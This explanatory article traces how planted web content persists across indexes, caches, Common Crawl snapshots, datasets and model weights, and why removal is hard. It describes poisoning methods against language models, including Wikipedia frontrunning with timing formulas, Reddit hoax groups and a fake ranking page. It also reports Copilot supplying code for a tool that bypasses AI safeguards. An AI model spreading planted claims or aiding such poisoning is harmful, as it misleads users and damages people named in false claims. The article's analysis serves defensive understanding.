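# Can planted web content be removed from AI models once it has been crawled?

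## What happens to a planted page after it is crawled?

Planted content is text that someone puts on the web to change what AI systems say or do. For example, they may want chatbots to recommend a brand or spread a political story. This can work because AI developers train models on huge amounts of text from public web pages, and because many chatbots also search the web while they answer. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) compares planted content to propaganda campaigns on social media, except that programs read it first. Some attackers want to reach a future model's users with particular claims. Others want to damage the model itself, for example by making it answer with nonsense whenever a certain phrase comes up.

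Whoever controls a web page can delete it quickly, but that doesn't remove any copies a crawler may already have made. A crawler is a program that moves from page to page across the web and copies what it finds. Search engines, archives and AI companies all run crawlers, and each keeps its copies for its own purposes.

A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its predictions depend on its weights, a very large set of numbers that hold what the model learned. Developers set the weights through training, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides into stages. In pretraining, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples through the model over weeks or months to give it a broad base of information. In fine-tuning, the developer trains that base model on additional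 data to suit it to a task or make it more useful in general. Retrieval happens after training and does not change the weights. When a user asks a question, the system looks up web pages or other documents and passes their text to the model along with the question. Planted content can therefore enter an answer through the weights or through a page the system has just retrieved.

### One page and its copies

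Suppose someone publishes a page on a free blogging service, made to look like a laboratory test report, claiming that the Tarnbrook kettle (an invented example) leaches lead into boiling water. At first, the only copy is on the blogging company's servers. The author and the company can delete it, but the kettle's manufacturer can only complain to them.

When a search crawler reaches the page, the search company stores the text in an index so that its software can find the page by the words on it. An index from which a chatbot fetches pages or passages while answering is called a retrieval index. Operators also keep cached copies, which are saved versions of a page or a whole answer, and serve them without fetching the original again. Assistants that carry notes from one conversation to the next can also store the claim. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues,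 2026), a survey of removal methods, lists long-term memories and records of an assistant's past actions among the places where it can remain.

A single crawl can serve more than one purpose. OpenAI runs OAI-SearchBot to gather pages for ChatGPT's search and GPTBot to gather text that may be used in training. A third program, ChatGPT-User, may open a page in response to a user's question. Site owners can allow one crawler and block another through robots.txt, a file of instructions for crawlers. If a site allows both the search crawler and the training crawler, OpenAI may use one crawl for both purposes.

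An index lags behind the live web, so the kettle page's entry can remain after the page is gone, until the crawler returns and finds nothing or someone requests an update. Google's *Refresh Outdated Content tool* lets people who do not own a page make that request once the page has disappeared or lost important content. The manufacturer could use it only after the blogging company had removed the text, because Google rejects such requests while the text is still online. Google also requires a separate request for each address where the page appears.

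A crawl snapshot is a dated, stored copy of the pages a crawler fetched, and it does not change when the live pages do. Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has archived the web since 2007, publishes snapshots that anyone can download for free. Malte Ostendorff and a colleague released the November 2025 snapshot, CC-MAIN-2025-47, as a set of WARC files, the standard archive format for web crawls. If the crawler fetched the kettle page that month, the page is still in one of those files. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Common Crawl's executive director, Rich Skrenta (2025), says the organisation cannot edit WARC files after publication without breaking their integrity.

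Raw crawls make poor training material because they are full of menus, spam and repeated text. Dataset builders use software to extract the main text from each page's code, filter the results by language, length and apparent quality, and remove duplicates. The result is called a derived dataset. Graf and colleagues point out that three openly documented examples, Dolma 3, DCLM and FineWeb, draw entirely or almost entirely on Common Crawl. If the kettle page gets through the filters, it becomes a poisoned document, meaning a training document that contains planted content, whether or not it proves effective. People who work with the dataset don't have to visit the blog again, so they may never learn that the page is gone. They can also miss formal objections. Common Crawl (2025) decided to publish the full list of legal opt-out requests it had received because many users of its data were unaware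 of them.

A developer then pretrains a model on the dataset, and whatever influence the page has passes into the weights. The developer may use the same dataset for its next model, or build that model by fine-tuning the existing one. Another firm may use distillation, training a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. The student could pick up the kettle claim even if its developer never had the page. If a developer releases an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, and the developer cannot change or delete the downloaded copies.

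| Copy | Who holds it | What deleting the live page does to it | Who can ask for removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live page | The site's owner and the hosting company | Removes it at once | The owner can delete it; anyone can complain to the owner or host |
| Search index and cached copy | Search companies and chatbot operators | Nothing until the crawler returns, the operator refreshes the entry or the cached copy expires | The page's owner; at Google, other people too, once the page or the text has gone |
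| Crawl snapshot | Archives such as Common Crawl; AI companies with crawlers of their own | Nothing | Publishers and rights-holders can ask Common Crawl, which filters the address from later crawls and hides it in its public tools |
| Derived dataset | Whoever built it, and everyone who downloaded it | Nothing | Anyone can write to the publisher, who can drop the document from the next version but cannot recall old downloads |
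| Weights | The developer; for open-weight models, everyone who downloaded them | Nothing | People in some jurisdictions can object to a developer's use of their personal data; a false claim about a kettle contains none |
| Later models | The same developer, or others who reused the data, the weights or the outputs | Nothing | Each developer needs a separate request |

### Why a model has no record to delete

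A derived dataset is still a collection of separate texts, so its owner can search it for "Tarnbrook", find the page and delete it. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with a trained model, where nobody can cleanly pick out a single training example and delete it from the weights.

The reason lies in how training works. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* uses the example of a sentence with its last word missing: "Instead of turning left, she turned ___." Early in training the model's guesses are close to random. After each guess the training software compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the weights slightly, so that the real continuation becomes more likely next time. With the kettle page, the word "lead" becomes a little more likely after "the Tarnbrook kettle leaches". In its simplest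 form, one such adjustment is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \, g_t(\theta_t)$$

Here $\theta_t$ stands for all the weights after $t$ steps, and $g_t$ is the gradient, a list of numbers giving the direction to move each weight that would increase the prediction errors. The minus sign reverses that direction, and $\eta$ is a small number that sets the step size.

The software normally computes $g_t$ from a batch of many documents, so the step that included the kettle page also reflects the other documents in its batch. That step changes a great many weights, most of them by tiny amounts, and the model also uses those weights for plumbing and French grammar. Every later step then starts from weights that the page has already changed. Even if the developer had saved the page's share of the original step and now subtracted it, the small differences that share made to later steps would remain.

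*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) reports that the people who build and train models typically do not know exactly what a model has retained or where, and that this remains an open scientific problem. OpenAI makes a stronger claim, that its models "do not store or retain copies" of their training data. That is right if a copy means a file that someone could locate and open, but it is too strong as a general statement because models memorise some texts. A text is memorised when training makes its particular sequence of words so much more probable than any alternative that the model can reproduce it almost word for word. Lemley and Cooper describe an experiment in which Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, generated a nearly verbatim copy of the first Harry Potter book. The researchers could establish this only by having the model produce the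 text, because they had no way to look it up in the weights.

The kettle page might leave a trace that specific, or it might only slightly strengthen the association between a brand name and a poison. Either way, the model contains no separate entry for the page that a developer could erase. A developer can train a new model on data that excludes the page, and researchers in a field called machine unlearning are looking for ways to get a similar result with less computing.

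### What "removal" can mean

People use "removal" for at least three goals: stopping a system from showing the content, deleting a copy of it, and ending its influence on a model. Xu and colleagues distinguish the operations for each goal because success at one is no evidence of success at another.

The kettle's manufacturer probably cares most about what customers see. A chatbot operator can stop showing the claim without changing the model's weights, either by filtering answers or by keeping the blog out of its search results. Stopping a model from expressing something that is still in its weights is called suppression. Some of the requests that companies accept from the public are for this kind of change. For example, OpenAI's *Training data summary pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* mentions that users can ask for certain personal information to be removed from ChatGPT's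 responses.

Removing a copy means deleting stored text, whether it is the live page, an index entry or a document in a dataset. Outsiders can check the deletion fairly easily if the store is public. But cleaning a dataset does not change models already trained on it. It only benefits future models, provided their developers use the cleaned version.

Removing the influence is the most demanding goal. No one can inspect the weights and confirm that the planted content is gone, so researchers compare the altered model with a retrained reference, a model trained from scratch without the documents. Xu and colleagues define removal as exact if the altered model's weights follow the same probability distribution as those produced by $\mathcal{A}(\mathcal{D}_r)$, where $\mathcal{A}$ is the training procedure and $\mathcal{D}_r$ is the training data $\mathcal{D}$ without the documents to remove,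 $\mathcal{D}_f$. The definition refers to a distribution because training involves chance, and two runs on identical data generally end with different weights. A model can match the reference's answers on a finite list of test questions without meeting this definition.

Even exact removal would not guarantee the manufacturer that the chatbot will stop making the claim about lead. The chatbot might retrieve a surviving copy of the page and repeat it, or the model might infer the claim from other material, such as true reports about lead in other kettles. Bogen and colleagues give the example of Spiderman. A developer could remove every copyrighted picture of him from the training data, and the resulting model might still generate something that looks like him, because these models generalise beyond the examples in their data.

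A planted page's author is often the person best placed to delete it, but will rarely do so, because they put it there for crawlers to copy. Often the author does not control the page anyway. Graf and colleagues study text that attackers post in the comment sections of other people's websites, where the site's owner decides what stays. Once the page has been crawled, crawl providers such as Common Crawl control their copies, and AI developers then choose what to filter and what to train on. Removal therefore usually falls to hosts, archives and developers, each of whom can act only on the copies they hold. Xu and colleagues distinguish the person who requests a removal from the party who approves it and the operator who carries it out, and they caution that an acknowledgement from an outside company does not verify that the company has removed anything. The kettle's manufacturer would have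 to write separately to the blogging company, the search engines, Common Crawl, every dataset publisher and every developer, and nobody could give it a complete list of those publishers and developers.

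## Do chatbots that search the web stop repeating a page once it is deleted?

If the blogging company deletes the page about the Tarnbrook kettle, a chatbot that searches the web will usually stop repeating its claim, though not necessarily that day. Some systems open the page again for each question, so they can't read it once it is deleted. Others answer from stored text and can keep repeating the claim until the operator updates or deletes that text. The delay can range from seconds to months, and users can rarely tell which kind of system they are using.

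### How old text gets into a new answer

When someone asks whether the Tarnbrook kettle is safe, the chatbot usually turns the question into one or more search queries. The search software looks these up in a retrieval index and returns a ranked list of results, each with an address, a title and often a snippet (a short extract from the page). The system then gets the text of the most promising pages, either by opening them live or by reading copies it already holds, and the model writes an answer from that text, normally with links.

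The search company DuckDuckGo says its optional Search Assist feature scans the web for relevant content, uses AI to write a brief answer from it and links to one or two sources. The links identify where the text came from, but they don't guarantee that the system opened the page that day or that the page still exists.

A deleted page can remain in the search index, so its title and snippet may still reach the model even if the chatbot can no longer open the page. If the claim is short, the title and snippet may be enough for the chatbot to repeat it. A cached copy can preserve the rest of the page. Operators may also save whole answers to common questions, because serving a saved answer costs less than running the search and the model again. A saved answer can still contain the claim about lead after the page has left the index.

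Many systems search passages instead of whole pages. The operator's software splits each page into passages of perhaps a few hundred words and converts each one into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that passages with similar meanings have similar lists. It also converts the user's question into an embedding, and the database returns the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's. The kettle page might produce five entries, and the operator has to find and delete all five.

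Some of these databases link each entry to its neighbours and search by following the links, so deleting an entry immediately can stop searches from reaching others. A common solution is to mark the entry as deleted, leave it out of search results, and purge it later when the software rebuilds that part of the database. Until then, the passage is still on disk. The chatbot can retrieve it again if a second copy of the database has not yet received the mark, or if someone restores an old backup.

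### How a site owner signals that a page has gone

A web server sends a numerical status code with every response, such as 404 for "not found" or 410 for "gone". Google's *Removals and SafeSearch reports tool*, a help page for site owners, lists either code as a way to remove a page from Google Search permanently. The owner doesn't need to file a request, because the address drops out of the results after Google's crawler next tries to open it. If a site replaces the kettle page with an apology but sends the code for a successful visit, the crawler gets no signal that the page is gone.

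An owner who wants to keep a page online but out of search results can add a noindex instruction to the page's code or to the server's response. Adding it to the response also works for PDFs and images. Google's *Block Search indexing with noindex* warns that its crawler has to revisit the page to find the instruction, which may take months, depending on how important the page is. The same wait should apply to a 404, which the crawler also receives only when it revisits.

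Google advises against using robots.txt to remove a page. A crawler that follows a block in that file won't open the page, so it will never read a noindex instruction on it.

Google also offers two request tools for people who don't want to wait:

| Action | Who can take it | Delay that Google gives | Result in Google Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the page and return 404 or 410 | Site owner | Until the next crawl | The page drops out |
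| Add noindex | Site owner | Until the next crawl, possibly months | The page drops out |
| Removals tool | Site owner, through a Google account that controls the site | Usually up to a day | Google hides the page for about six months |
| Refresh Outdated Content tool | Anyone with a Google account who does not own the page | Possibly a few days | The page drops out if it has gone; if only its text has changed, Google clears the snippet until the next crawl |

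Google's quickest tool only hides the page for six months, during which Google can still crawl it. The page can reappear afterwards unless the owner has also deleted it, put it behind a password or added noindex. Google tells owners who hid a page before deleting it to cancel the block and apply it again, which clears any version Google crawled in between.

The kettle's manufacturer does not own the blog, so it would have to use the refresh tool. If the blogger keeps the page but deletes the sentence about lead, Google may ask the manufacturer for one or two words from the old snippet that are no longer on the page. If Google approves the request, it clears the snippet, but the page can still appear in results until the crawler returns.

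These tools also affect only Google Search. Microsoft, OpenAI and Perplexity run their own crawlers, and a request to Google does not change their indexes. A 404, by contrast, reaches every crawler that revisits the page. Google's instructions for the two tools describe ordinary search results and do not mention AI Overviews, the AI-written answers that often appear above them, so they give no separate deadline for removing content from those answers.

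### How long a deleted page can stay in answers

The delay has two main parts. Let $R$ be the number of days between the deletion and the crawler's next visit, and let $L$ be the number of days for which the system keeps a cached copy. If the operator's software drops the page from the index as soon as the crawler receives the 404, the longest possible exposure is

$$E_{\max} = R + L$$

The two periods add up because the chatbot can make a new cached copy just before the crawler returns. Here is how that might go for the kettle page, with invented figures of 30 days for $R$ and seven for $L$:

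- **2 March:** The blogging company deletes the page, and its server starts returning a 404.
- **1 April, morning:** A user asks about the kettle. The chatbot finds the old text in its index, repeats the claim about lead, and saves the answer for seven days.
- **1 April, afternoon:** The crawler tries the address, receives the 404, and the software removes the page from the index.
- **8 April:** The saved answer expires.

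The claim was still appearing in chatbot answers 37 days after the page was deleted. The page had been gone from the search index for the last seven of those days, so someone who checked only the search results would have thought the problem was over.

A refresh request shortens the wait for the search index to update. If the manufacturer files one on 2 March and Google approves it on 5 March, a seven-day cache based on Google's results will be clear by 12 March. A chatbot that uses another index could still repeat the claim until April, so the public remains exposed until the slowest system drops it.

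Outsiders seldom know $R$ in advance. If a crawler returned exactly every 60 days and the page were deleted at a random point in that cycle, the wait would average 30 days and could reach 60. Google's warning about unimportant pages suggests that a crawler may take longer to return to an obscure blog than to a major newspaper. The longer wait is a problem for the manufacturer because an obscure blog can easily be the only source on a question that few people ask.

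$L$ can also be hard to determine. Some caches reset a saved copy's expiry time whenever someone uses it, so a popular answer could last indefinitely. When one cache refills from another, their lifetimes add up. A chatbot that opens the page during every conversation avoids most of this because its request fails once the page is deleted, but the operator still has to make sure it doesn't fall back on the old snippet.

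### Copilot and the vanished repositories

The clearest example of a lingering cached copy involves leaked code rather than planted content, but a cache stores both the same way. The code was on GitHub, a site where programmers keep projects in folders called repositories, which their owners can make public or private.

In August 2024 Lasso, an Israeli company that sells security products for AI systems, began investigating a claim that ChatGPT was exposing private repositories. Lasso's *Wayback Copilot* (2025) reports a test on one of the company's own GitHub repositories, which staff had briefly left public by mistake before making it private. GitHub then returned a 404 to outsiders. ChatGPT, which according to Lasso used Microsoft's Bing for its searches, sometimes confirmed that the repository existed but gave none of its contents. Microsoft's own assistant, Copilot, returned real data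 from when the repository was public.

Bing's index still listed the repository, and Microsoft also held cached copies of the pages, which anyone could open through a small arrow beside a search result. ChatGPT apparently had only the listing, whereas Copilot had the cached text, which seems to explain the difference between them. An index entry alone can still cause problems. When the researchers asked ChatGPT about another private repository, it said that it had no access and then made up hypothetical contents based on the name. The title of a planted page may also contain the whole message, as in "Lead found in Tarnbrook kettles".

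Lasso then tried to measure the scale of the problem. It listed organisations' repositories that had been public at some point in 2024, checked which now returned a 404, and searched Bing for cached pages from those. Lasso found material from 20,580 repositories and 16,290 organisations, including Microsoft, Google and IBM, along with more than 300 private keys, tokens and other secrets.

TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories exposed via Microsoft Copilot* reports that Copilot could still reach more than 20,000 repositories. That goes somewhat beyond Lasso's own account, which says its researchers collected that many from Bing's cache but describes only individual tests in Copilot. Lasso also had a commercial reason to publicise a large number. Lasso's test on its own repository is better evidence, because its staff knew what the files contained and could recognise them in Copilot's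 answer.

In a press release, Lasso (2025) says it notified Microsoft in November 2024. By Lasso's account, Microsoft rated the issue "low severity" and considered the caching acceptable, but within two weeks it removed the links to cached pages and closed public access to the cache. The dates don't quite agree. TechRadar reports that the links were removed in December 2024, while Lasso says in its press release that Microsoft restricted access in January 2025.

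Copilot could still access the copies after that. On 14 January 2025 the researchers asked it about a tool for bypassing the safeguards on Microsoft's AI services. Copilot supplied the code, although the tool's repository was no longer on GitHub and Microsoft was taking legal action against the group behind it.

Microsoft had removed public access to the cache, but Copilot could still read it. For someone trying to get a page removed, this was arguably worse than leaving the cache links in place, because they could no longer check what the cache still held. These tests are from early 2025, and Microsoft may well have changed Copilot since. They still show that a 404 on the original site is poor evidence that an assistant can no longer access the text, even when the public cached copy is gone too.

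### Correcting an answer while the page stays up

Even while a page is still online, an operator can drop its address from the results, exclude the whole site, or replace a particular answer.

DuckDuckGo had to do something similar in June 2026, after a Search Assist answer stated that Donald Trump and JD Vance had died of rabies. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026) dates the incident to 25 June. The answer cited a false article on a site called WKNA49 and an unrelated ABC News report. The story came from r/poisonai, a Reddit group whose members invent false stories for AI systems to pick up. One post, quoted in AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), gave Vance's age as 205 and claimed he had infected Trump by biting him.

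The model is much more likely to have retrieved the story from the web than to have stored it in its weights, although AdNews says the model "absorbed" it. The invented death was dated 7 June, less than three weeks before the incident, and the answer linked to a web page that reported it. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*, notes that DuckDuckGo's AI features run on models from Anthropic, Mistral AI and OpenAI. DuckDuckGo could not have retrained Claude or GPT-5.4, and removing a retrieved claim would not have required it.

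The company said that someone had "deliberately tricked" Search Assist, fixed the result and said it was planning updates. On 19 August, AdNews reported that the answer appeared to have stayed fixed. The group that started the story, r/poisonai, was still active. Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against the group because it was clearly satire, so its posts would not generally count as misleading under Reddit's rules.

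This case shows why retrieval is the easiest layer to correct. The planted text is still separate from the model and has a web address, which the answer may link to. Once the operator excludes that text and clears any saved answers, the next user gets a different result, with no change to the model. Blocking the WKNA49 article would help with every question that might lead to it, while replacing the answer to "Did Trump die?" would leave other wordings exposed. Neither fix would stop another company's chatbot from finding the same article.

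Publishing a correction elsewhere on the web is less dependable. BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain tested how easily he could influence AI answers by writing a page on his personal website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first and cited a South Dakota contest that never took place. According to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, Google's data showed almost no searches on the subject, so his page had little competition.

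Germain told Scientific American, in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, that Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking within 24 hours. Google's crawler may take months to revisit a page. These figures are hard to compare directly, since the first is a single anecdote and the second an upper range, but a planted page can evidently get into answers much faster than the normal process might remove it.

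Germain then revealed the hoax in a BBC article. Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, tried to take his title by publishing a page about a later contest that she had won, but the chatbot she was trying to influence still named Germain as the champion. Germain guesses that this was because the BBC article and several blog posts had repeated the claim, even while calling it untrue. Search software that matches words and topics could easily count all of these as relevant pages. This was only one attempt, and Notopoulos's page may have failed for other reasons. Still, it suggests that a manufacturer should be cautious about filling its own website with articles about lead in Tarnbrook kettles.

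Google and OpenAI told Germain that they already knew about this kind of manipulation and were working on it. During the interview, the host searched Google for the best hula-hooping traffic cops, another subject Germain had published invented facts about. The AI Overview named two of his imaginary officers and drew on his website. That page was still online, so the search doesn't show how quickly Google would have reacted to a deletion. It does show that Google had not corrected this example, even though it knew about the trick and another of Germain's examples had been publicized.

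### What stays behind after the index is clean

According to Google, if an address is unreachable when its owner uses the removals tool, the block expires, and Google treats anything that later appears there as a new page that can show up in results. This helps owners who want to reuse an address, but it also means that a past removal would not block the kettle story if someone put it back there or posted a copy on a different blog.

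False pages can also imitate real ones that no longer exist. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a test in which the company Podqi asked chatbots where to buy products from about 151 brands. Risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Some of the sites sold knockoffs or impersonated working retailers, while others posed as shops that had closed. Of the answers that showed a risky site, 57% recommended it and only 9% warned against it.

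Podqi counted sites that were available to shoppers, so its percentages don't measure how often chatbots cite deleted pages. They are more useful for checking how well operators screen what their systems retrieve. Smaller brands appeared to suffer most, perhaps because fewer genuine pages compete with the false ones. A little-known kettle manufacturer would have the same problem, because each new copy of the planted page could quickly become one of the main sources on its product.

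The hardest text to remove may be in the user's own conversation. Suppose someone asked about the kettle in February and returns to the same conversation in May. The system will normally pass the earlier messages to the model again, including the chatbot's own statement about lead. If the user asks only for a cheaper alternative, the chatbot may not search again, and the February answer still influences its advice.

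An agent (an assistant that carries out tasks over many steps) may also keep the claim in its long-term memory. After helping someone choose kitchen equipment, it might save "Avoid Tarnbrook: kettles leach lead". Deleting the blog page or removing it from Google's index does not change this note. The note may not record which page it came from, and a search for the planted sentence could miss it because the assistant wrote it in its own words.

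Users can delete such a note if the assistant lets them see it and they realise it is false. The operator could do more by storing the source address with every note and checking that address again before the assistant relies on the note. This would still fail for conclusions the assistant drew from several pages and for notes it copied from another agent. In those cases, the assistant may keep advising its user to buy a different kettle even after the blogging company, the manufacturer and Google have done everything they can.

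## Can a page be deleted from a stored web crawl?

A developer can still train a model on the page about the Tarnbrook kettle long after chatbots have stopped retrieving it, because the training text comes from stored crawls. An archive could delete a single page from its stored crawls with modest work, but Common Crawl doesn't edit files once it has published them. The steps it takes instead don't change what people get when they download the older files.

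### How Common Crawl stores a page

Common Crawl publishes a new snapshot about once a month. Its *October 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) describes the latest, which covers pages fetched between 5 and 18 October. The snapshot contains 2.16 billion web pages, or about 408 terabytes before compression. Roughly 830 million of the addresses were new, so the crawler had visited the other 1.3 billion or so before. A page that stays online for a year may therefore be in several snapshots, and deleting it from one does not remove it from the others.

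A page may also be in none of the crawls. In 2025 Common Crawl said it chooses pages from a list of over a trillion, so one crawl covers roughly 0.2% of the list.

A WARC file is a long series of records, each holding what a server sent back for one address and details such as the time of the request. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) lists 100,000 of these files, totaling 84.78 tebibytes compressed. Each file averages a little under a gigabyte and about 21,000 pages. The release also includes 100,000 WAT files, which hold metadata, and 100,000 WET files, which hold only the pages' text. A snapshot that includes the kettle page therefore contains the claim about lead at least twice, in a WARC file and in a WET file.

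The files are not sorted by site. One site's pages can be scattered over thousands of them, according to *Common Crawl as an Alternative Data Source for Website Restoration*, a guide from Archivarix, a company that rebuilds lost websites. Common Crawl publishes a separate index for finding pages. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, describes the index as a table with one row per crawled page, including a pointer to the page's bytes. For the kettle page, the pointer might give file 48,213, a starting position of byte 610,422,900 and a length of 9,480 bytes. A program can use the pointer to fetch the page without downloading the rest of the file.

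Later visits don't overwrite earlier snapshots, so Common Crawl still has the text after the blogging company deletes the page. If the crawler returns the next month, Common Crawl stores the server's error message in a separate set of files for unsuccessful requests.

### Excluding, hiding and erasing

| Action | What Common Crawl changes | Effect on files it has already published |
|---|---|---|
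| Exclude a site | The crawler skips it from then on | None |
| Hide an index entry | The public search tools stop returning the address | None |
| Erase a record | It replaces the file with a version that lacks the page | New downloads lack the page; earlier downloads still have it |

A site owner can exclude a site from Common Crawl by blocking its crawler, CCBot, in robots.txt or by sending a legal opt-out request. For the kettle page, the blogging company would have to decide this, and it may not want to exclude all its other customers' blogs from future crawls over one page.

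Hiding an index entry makes a page harder to look up by its address, but people who build training datasets usually read the WARC or WET files from beginning to end, so they don't need the index. The lists of files are public, and anyone with an older copy of the index can still go straight to the page. Common Crawl has also been making the files easier to read. Its *Introducing warc2zip* describes a tool, released in November 2026, that turns WARC files into zip files that ordinary software can open.

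Erasing a record is harder, mostly because the index locates each record by its position in the file. If an engineer cuts 9,480 bytes out of the middle of a file, every later record shifts by that amount and the index points to the wrong place for each one. The engineer could instead replace the record with a harmless one of the same length, but the file would still differ from the one researchers used in earlier studies. Someone would also have to replace every other public copy. Common Crawl keeps its archive of more than ten petabytes on Amazon's servers and has also kept parts of it on Hugging Face since April 2026.

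Removing one page this way is still a small job. If the kettle page is in three snapshots of August's size, Common Crawl would have to replace three WARC files, three WAT files and three WET files, between three and four gigabytes in all. To remove a newspaper whose articles were in 5,000 WARC files in each of 100 snapshots (both figures are invented), it would have to rewrite half a million WARC files, or more than 400 terabytes.

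### The publishers' dispute

On 4 November 2025, The Atlantic reported that Common Crawl still had articles that publishers had asked it to remove. PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*, a trade-press account of the investigation, describes some of the evidence. The storage system's record of when each file last changed showed no sign that anyone had altered a content file since 2016. The search function on Common Crawl's website also returned misleading results for certain domains.

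The complainants included The New York Times and the Danish Rights Alliance, which represents Danish publishers. The Times had a particular interest in the archive because it had claimed in its 2023 lawsuit against OpenAI that Common Crawl made up 60% of GPT-3's training mix. Tobitt (2026), in *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*, writes that Common Crawl had agreed to remove the Times's content and confirmed the Danish request. The Atlantic found that material from both was still available.

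Skrenta, Common Crawl's executive director, replied the same day and denied lying to publishers. He repeated that editing a published WARC file would break its integrity, and said Common Crawl had made the changes publishers requested as far as technically possible. He also said that the public search tools were not designed to confirm removal, and that a "no captures" result reflects how the index was generated, not what Common Crawl stores.

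The two sides disagreed less about the facts than their language suggests. Neither claimed that the old records were gone, and they mainly disagreed about whether Common Crawl had misled publishers into thinking so. Skrenta's explanation of "no captures" seems accurate, but it does little to answer that accusation. A publisher who asks for removal, then searches for its own domain and finds nothing, will naturally conclude that the request worked, even though the same result could mean that the crawler had never visited the site.

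His argument about the file format is weaker. A WARC file is an ordinary file that its owner can replace, so he goes too far in telling The Atlantic, as quoted by PPC Land, "You can't delete anything from it." Archivists have good reasons for not replacing these files, but they do so as a matter of policy. News Media Alliance's *Letter to Common Crawl* (2026) points out that Common Crawl reserves the right in its terms of use to remove any crawled content at any time.

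The Alliance, an American trade body, sent that letter on 29 April 2026. It said some of its members had asked for removal more than two and a half years earlier, without success. It wanted Common Crawl to promise publicly to remove content swiftly when a publisher asks. It also attached a long list of domains to exclude from future crawls, including those of CNN, NBC and USA Today. By June, the Alliance's entry in Common Crawl's opt-out registry covered more than 900 news websites.

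Digital Content Next, which represents many large American publishers, followed in June with a cease-and-desist letter demanding that Common Crawl stop collecting its members' protected content and remove what it already had. According to Tobitt, the letter alleged that Common Crawl had in some cases confirmed it was complying, then said after long delays that the cost of solving technical problems had prevented it. If that is true, money was a bigger obstacle than the file format, which is plausible given how much rewriting a newspaper's archive would require. The group's lawyers were considering whether Common Crawl's statements amounted to misrepresentation. Skrenta declined to comment on the letter, and no lawsuit against Common Crawl appears to have followed by early December.

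The one report of a large removal is Digital Applied's *Publishers vs Common Crawl* (2026), a marketing agency's article. It mentions that more than two million Dutch articles were removed in November 2025 after action by BREIN, a Dutch anti-piracy group. This is weak evidence, and "removed" could mean either that Common Crawl rewrote the files or that it hid the index entries.

### What carries over to planted content

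The technical side of the dispute applies to the kettle page largely unchanged, but the legal side mostly doesn't, because the manufacturer has no copyright in the blog post. If anyone does, it is probably the person who planted it.

The manufacturer could argue instead that the page is false and harmful. But then someone at Common Crawl would have to decide whether Tarnbrook kettles leach lead, which is much harder than checking who owns a domain. A company whose kettles did leach lead could send the same request.

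Publishers also ask for whole sites to be removed, and they can list those sites. Planted text may be a single comment under a newspaper article, and excluding the whole newspaper would remove far more good text than bad. To avoid that, Common Crawl would need to accept requests to remove individual pages, or even passages within them.

There are also reasons to keep the old copy. Common Crawl analysed 584,107 llms.txt files (files that website owners write for language models to read) from its July 2026 crawl and found that a few contained prompt injections (text that tries to give a model unauthorised instructions). It could check the files after the crawl because it had stored them. Someone investigating the kettle story would also want the dated copy, for example to work out which models' training data might include the story.

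A shared list of pages to leave out of training data would avoid much of this trouble, because dataset builders could skip those pages while the archive stayed intact. The opt-out registry already does something like this for publishers' sites. In a submission to a British government consultation, Common Crawl argued that those who train on the data, rather than the archive, should apply any opt-outs. This position serves the archive's interests, but it is also reasonable for planted content, since historians and investigators may need a page that is almost certainly unnecessary for training a language model.

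The list would only work if dataset builders used it. The News Media Alliance complains that Common Crawl puts the registry among 27 items at the bottom of its home page and doesn't tell users there to avoid the listed sites' content. A list of planted pages would need better publicity and a way to challenge false entries.

### Edits that outlive their correction

Even a very quick deletion fails if a snapshot is taken first. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) describe how an attacker could exploit this on Wikipedia, where volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes. They call the attack frontrunning poisoning. Wikipedia forbids crawlers from scraping the live site, so training datasets normally use its dumps, which are periodic copies of the whole encyclopedia. If an attacker edits an article just before the dump software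 copies it, the edit goes into the dump, and a volunteer who reverts it ten minutes later fixes only the live article.

To do it, the attacker has to know when the software will reach the article. In 2022, when the researchers studied the process, English Wikipedia's dumps began on the 1st and 20th of each month and took nearly a day. Several programs ran in parallel, each going through its share of the articles in order and at much the same speed every time. Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, also published the start times. An attacker could therefore predict the copying time of article $i$ from the previous dump:

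$$\hat{t}_i = t_0 + (t_{i,\text{prev}} - t_{0,\text{prev}})$$

Here $t_0$ is when the new dump starts, and the part in brackets is how long the software took to reach the article in the previous dump. If it took 9 hours and 20 minutes to reach the article on kettles last time, and the new dump starts at 01:00, the predicted time is 10:20. The researchers had to infer the earlier copying times from which edits the previous dump included. Even so, most of their predictions were right to within about half an hour.

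An edit made too late misses the dump, and one made too early may be gone before the software arrives. The researchers estimated the share of articles for which an edit would avoid both problems:

$$A(a) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{i \in D} \bigl(1 - p_i(a)\bigr)\, m_i(a)$$

$D$ is the set of articles, and $a$ is an adjustment to the predicted time, such as half an hour earlier. The term $p_i(a)$ is the probability that someone reverts the edit before the software copies the article, and $m_i(a)$ is 1 if the edit comes in time and 0 otherwise. To estimate how quickly volunteers revert edits, the researchers looked at 18 months of real edits and found that about 32% of reversions took more than an hour.

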